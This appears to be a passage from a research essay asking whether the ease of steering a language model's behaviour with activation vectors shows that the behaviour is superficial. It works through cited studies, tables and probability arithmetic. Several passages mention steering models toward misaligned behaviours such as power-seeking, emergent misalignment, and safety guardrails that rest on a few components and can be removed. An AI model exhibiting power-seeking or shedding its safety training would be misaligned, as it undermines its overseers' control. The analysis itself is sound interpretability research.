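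A reasoning model backtracks when it stops partway through a solution and tries something else. Finetuning adds this behaviour, but the direction associated with it is already present in the base model. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the written reasoning of a model built on Llama 3.1 8B through the base model, and computed a vector from the base model's activations shortly before each point where the reasoning model had backtracked.

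Adding this vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack more, about as much as adding a vector from its own activations did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The fine-tuning seems to have taught the model a new use for an existing representation, though the study covered only one reasoning model.

### A table of mismatches

Researchers have steered all the behaviours in this table, at least partly. A blank cell means that there seems to be no direct evidence.

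| Behaviour | Localized | Cheap to reverse | Not goal-directed | Narrow | Absent from the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Wang and Veitch: not shown, since edits to random heads work as well | | | | Du and colleagues: no |
| Output language | Srivastav: not in any single layer | Srivastav: yes, a prompt works 83–100% of the time | | | |
| Backtracking | Ward and colleagues: probably not, since the direction is only part of the mechanism | | | | Ward and colleagues: yes, though the direction is present |
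| Refusal | Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu: largely, in one model | Work cited by Chen, Perin and colleagues: yes | | | Du and colleagues: partly |
| Emergent misalignment | *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*: largely, to one direction | | | Domingues and colleagues: no | |
| Seeking a target in a maze | Mini and colleagues: only partly | | Mini and colleagues: no | | |

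The truthfulness row combines two slightly different behaviours, because Du and colleagues studied verdicts on statements while Wang and Veitch studied answers to questions that invite misconceptions.

A behaviour can be superficial in one sense but not in another. A prompt can usually change the output language, although no single layer controls it. One direction accounts for most of the emergent misalignment in some models, even though the behaviour is broad. Truthfulness and backtracking can both be steered, but only truthfulness was present before post-training.

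One of these senses implies another. If a few components are necessary for a behaviour and do nothing else, switching them off suppresses it, and specifying which ones takes little information. In a model with 1,024 attention heads, the list takes at most 1,024 bits, or 128 bytes. Output language is a counterexample to the converse, because suppressing it takes little information even though it does not depend on a few components that do nothing else.

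Even this implication covers only suppression. The *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* calls safety training superficial and proposes that only a few essential components establish a model's safety guardrails. But it also reports that freezing some of those components during later fine-tuning helps the model stay safe. Developers who know where a behaviour is located can therefore protect it and make it more durable. It could also be easy for a probe to detect an implanted behaviour that safety training fails to remove.

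### How often does steering work on deep behaviours?

Steering could still be useful evidence if it rarely worked on behaviours that are not superficial. An early survey, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), suggests that steering often fails. They applied CAA to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about personality and opinions, in two chat models. They defined steerability as the slope of the line relating the strength of the vector to the log-odds of the target answer, so a steerability of 2 means that each extra unit of the vector adds 2 to the log-odds.

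Many behaviours barely responded to steering, and on several sets of questions the vector pushed the model the wrong way almost half the time. Steerability in one model predicted steerability in the other fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.77), so the differences between behaviours aren't just noise. But steerability doesn't depend only on the behaviour, since some sets were easier to steer when the target answer was A and others when it was B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters when they made the vectors.

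Later experiments scored written replies instead of answer letters and had more success with traits that few people would call superficial. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (also titled *What Can We Actually Steer?*), Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and scored the results out of 100.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
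| Personality traits, such as neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as power-seeking | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak found neuroticism easier to steer than talking like a pirate, which is a reason to doubt that ease of steering is a sign of superficiality. They suggest that a vector can shift a disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate Marie Curie. The ranking is not very secure, because in another of their experiments, character types and formatting ranked ahead of personality when each was steered at its best strength. The steered replies were also much less coherent than the prompted ones, with average coherence scores of 49.3 and about 88.

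Formatting is about as close to the surface as a behaviour can get, and it can be surprisingly hard to steer. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models towards 150 concepts. A third were features of the text, such as emojis or capital letters, a third were moves such as asking a clarifying question, and a third were topics or personas. An attempt succeeded if the reply was coherent and showed the concept. These are the success rates for vectors made by subtracting averages:

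| Model | Features of the text | Conversational moves | Topics and personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.3% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12.2% | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.2% | 20.6% | 19.5% |

The figures include every strength that Fan and colleagues tried, so low figures don't mean that most concepts are unsteerable. If a concept works at 9 of 45 strengths, its success rate is 20%, but a developer who picked one of those 9 could steer it every time. The comparison between columns is more informative and goes against the idea that shallow things are easier to steer.

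Steering can also affect reasoning about other people's beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) uses stories in which a character has a true or false belief about where an object is. When the belief was true, adding a vector made the model give the wrong one of the story's two locations 31% of the time. When the belief was false, subtracting the vector did so only 5% of the time. The fact that a vector can sometimes disrupt this kind of reasoning is not a good reason to call it superficial.

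### What a success is worth

The numbers here are only illustrative, because none of these surveys classifies behaviours as shallow or deep in any of the five senses. "Shallow" means superficial in whichever sense is being discussed, and "deep" means not superficial in that sense.

Suppose there are 100 shallow behaviours and 100 deep ones, and steering works on 90 of the shallow ones and 80 of the deep ones. Successful steering then raises the probability that a behaviour is shallow only from 50% to 53% (90 of 170). If steering works on just 30 of the deep ones, the probability rises to 75% (90 of 120).

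| Share of deep behaviours that can be steered | Probability of "shallow" after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 30% | 75% | 13% |

In both cases, a failure would shift the probability further than a success would. But the table assumes that steering fails on only 10% of shallow behaviours, and real failures often have other causes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that a probe could predict quite well how committed an agent was to its next action, but changing the same activations did not reliably control the action. It warns against concluding that those activations are causally irrelevant, since the experiments tried only certain layers and directions.

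A stricter test can be more informative even if fewer shallow behaviours pass it. Suppose the test also requires the steering vector to leave similar, wanted behaviour unchanged, and that 60% of shallow behaviours and 10% of deep ones pass. A pass would then raise the probability that a behaviour is shallow from 50% to 86%.

### Do the senses tend to occur together?

Someone could accept that the five senses are distinct but argue that they usually occur together, so that superficiality in one sense is evidence of superficiality in the others, just as a fever is evidence of an infection without logically implying one. A plausible reason is that simple behaviours may need few components, little training data and no planning.

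This reply is compatible with the mismatches in the table, because a strong correlation allows for a handful of chosen exceptions. But nobody seems to have measured several of the senses across a large set of behaviours. Researchers can't yet reliably predict even which behaviours are steerable. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls predicting this from a description of the behaviour a long-term aspiration, and *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) treats whether control can be systematic and predictable as an open question. Bas and Novak found a correlation of −0.05 between steering success and an obvious predictor, the distance between the positive and negative examples.

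Correlations also don't chain together reliably. Suppose steerability has a correlation of 0.6 with being localized, which has a correlation of 0.6 with not being goal-directed. The correlation between steerability and not being goal-directed could still be as low as

0.6 × 0.6 − √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28

Even good evidence that steerable behaviours are localized, and that localized behaviours are usually mere habits, would not show that steerable behaviours are usually mere habits. Someone would have to measure the correlation between being steerable and being a mere habit directly.

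To do so, researchers could choose 100 behaviours before trying to steer any of them, since published examples probably over-represent successes. People who don't know the steering results would use a separate test to judge whether each behaviour is shallow in the sense in question. The researchers would then report what share of the shallow behaviours and what share of the deep ones could be steered, ideally in several models.

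With about 50 behaviours of each kind, such a study could easily distinguish steering that works on 80% of deep behaviours from steering that works on only 30%. Distinguishing 80% from 90% would be harder, but a difference that small would make steering weak evidence anyway. Testing for goals would take the most work, since each behaviour would need its own sets of invented documents like the ones Højmark and colleagues wrote.
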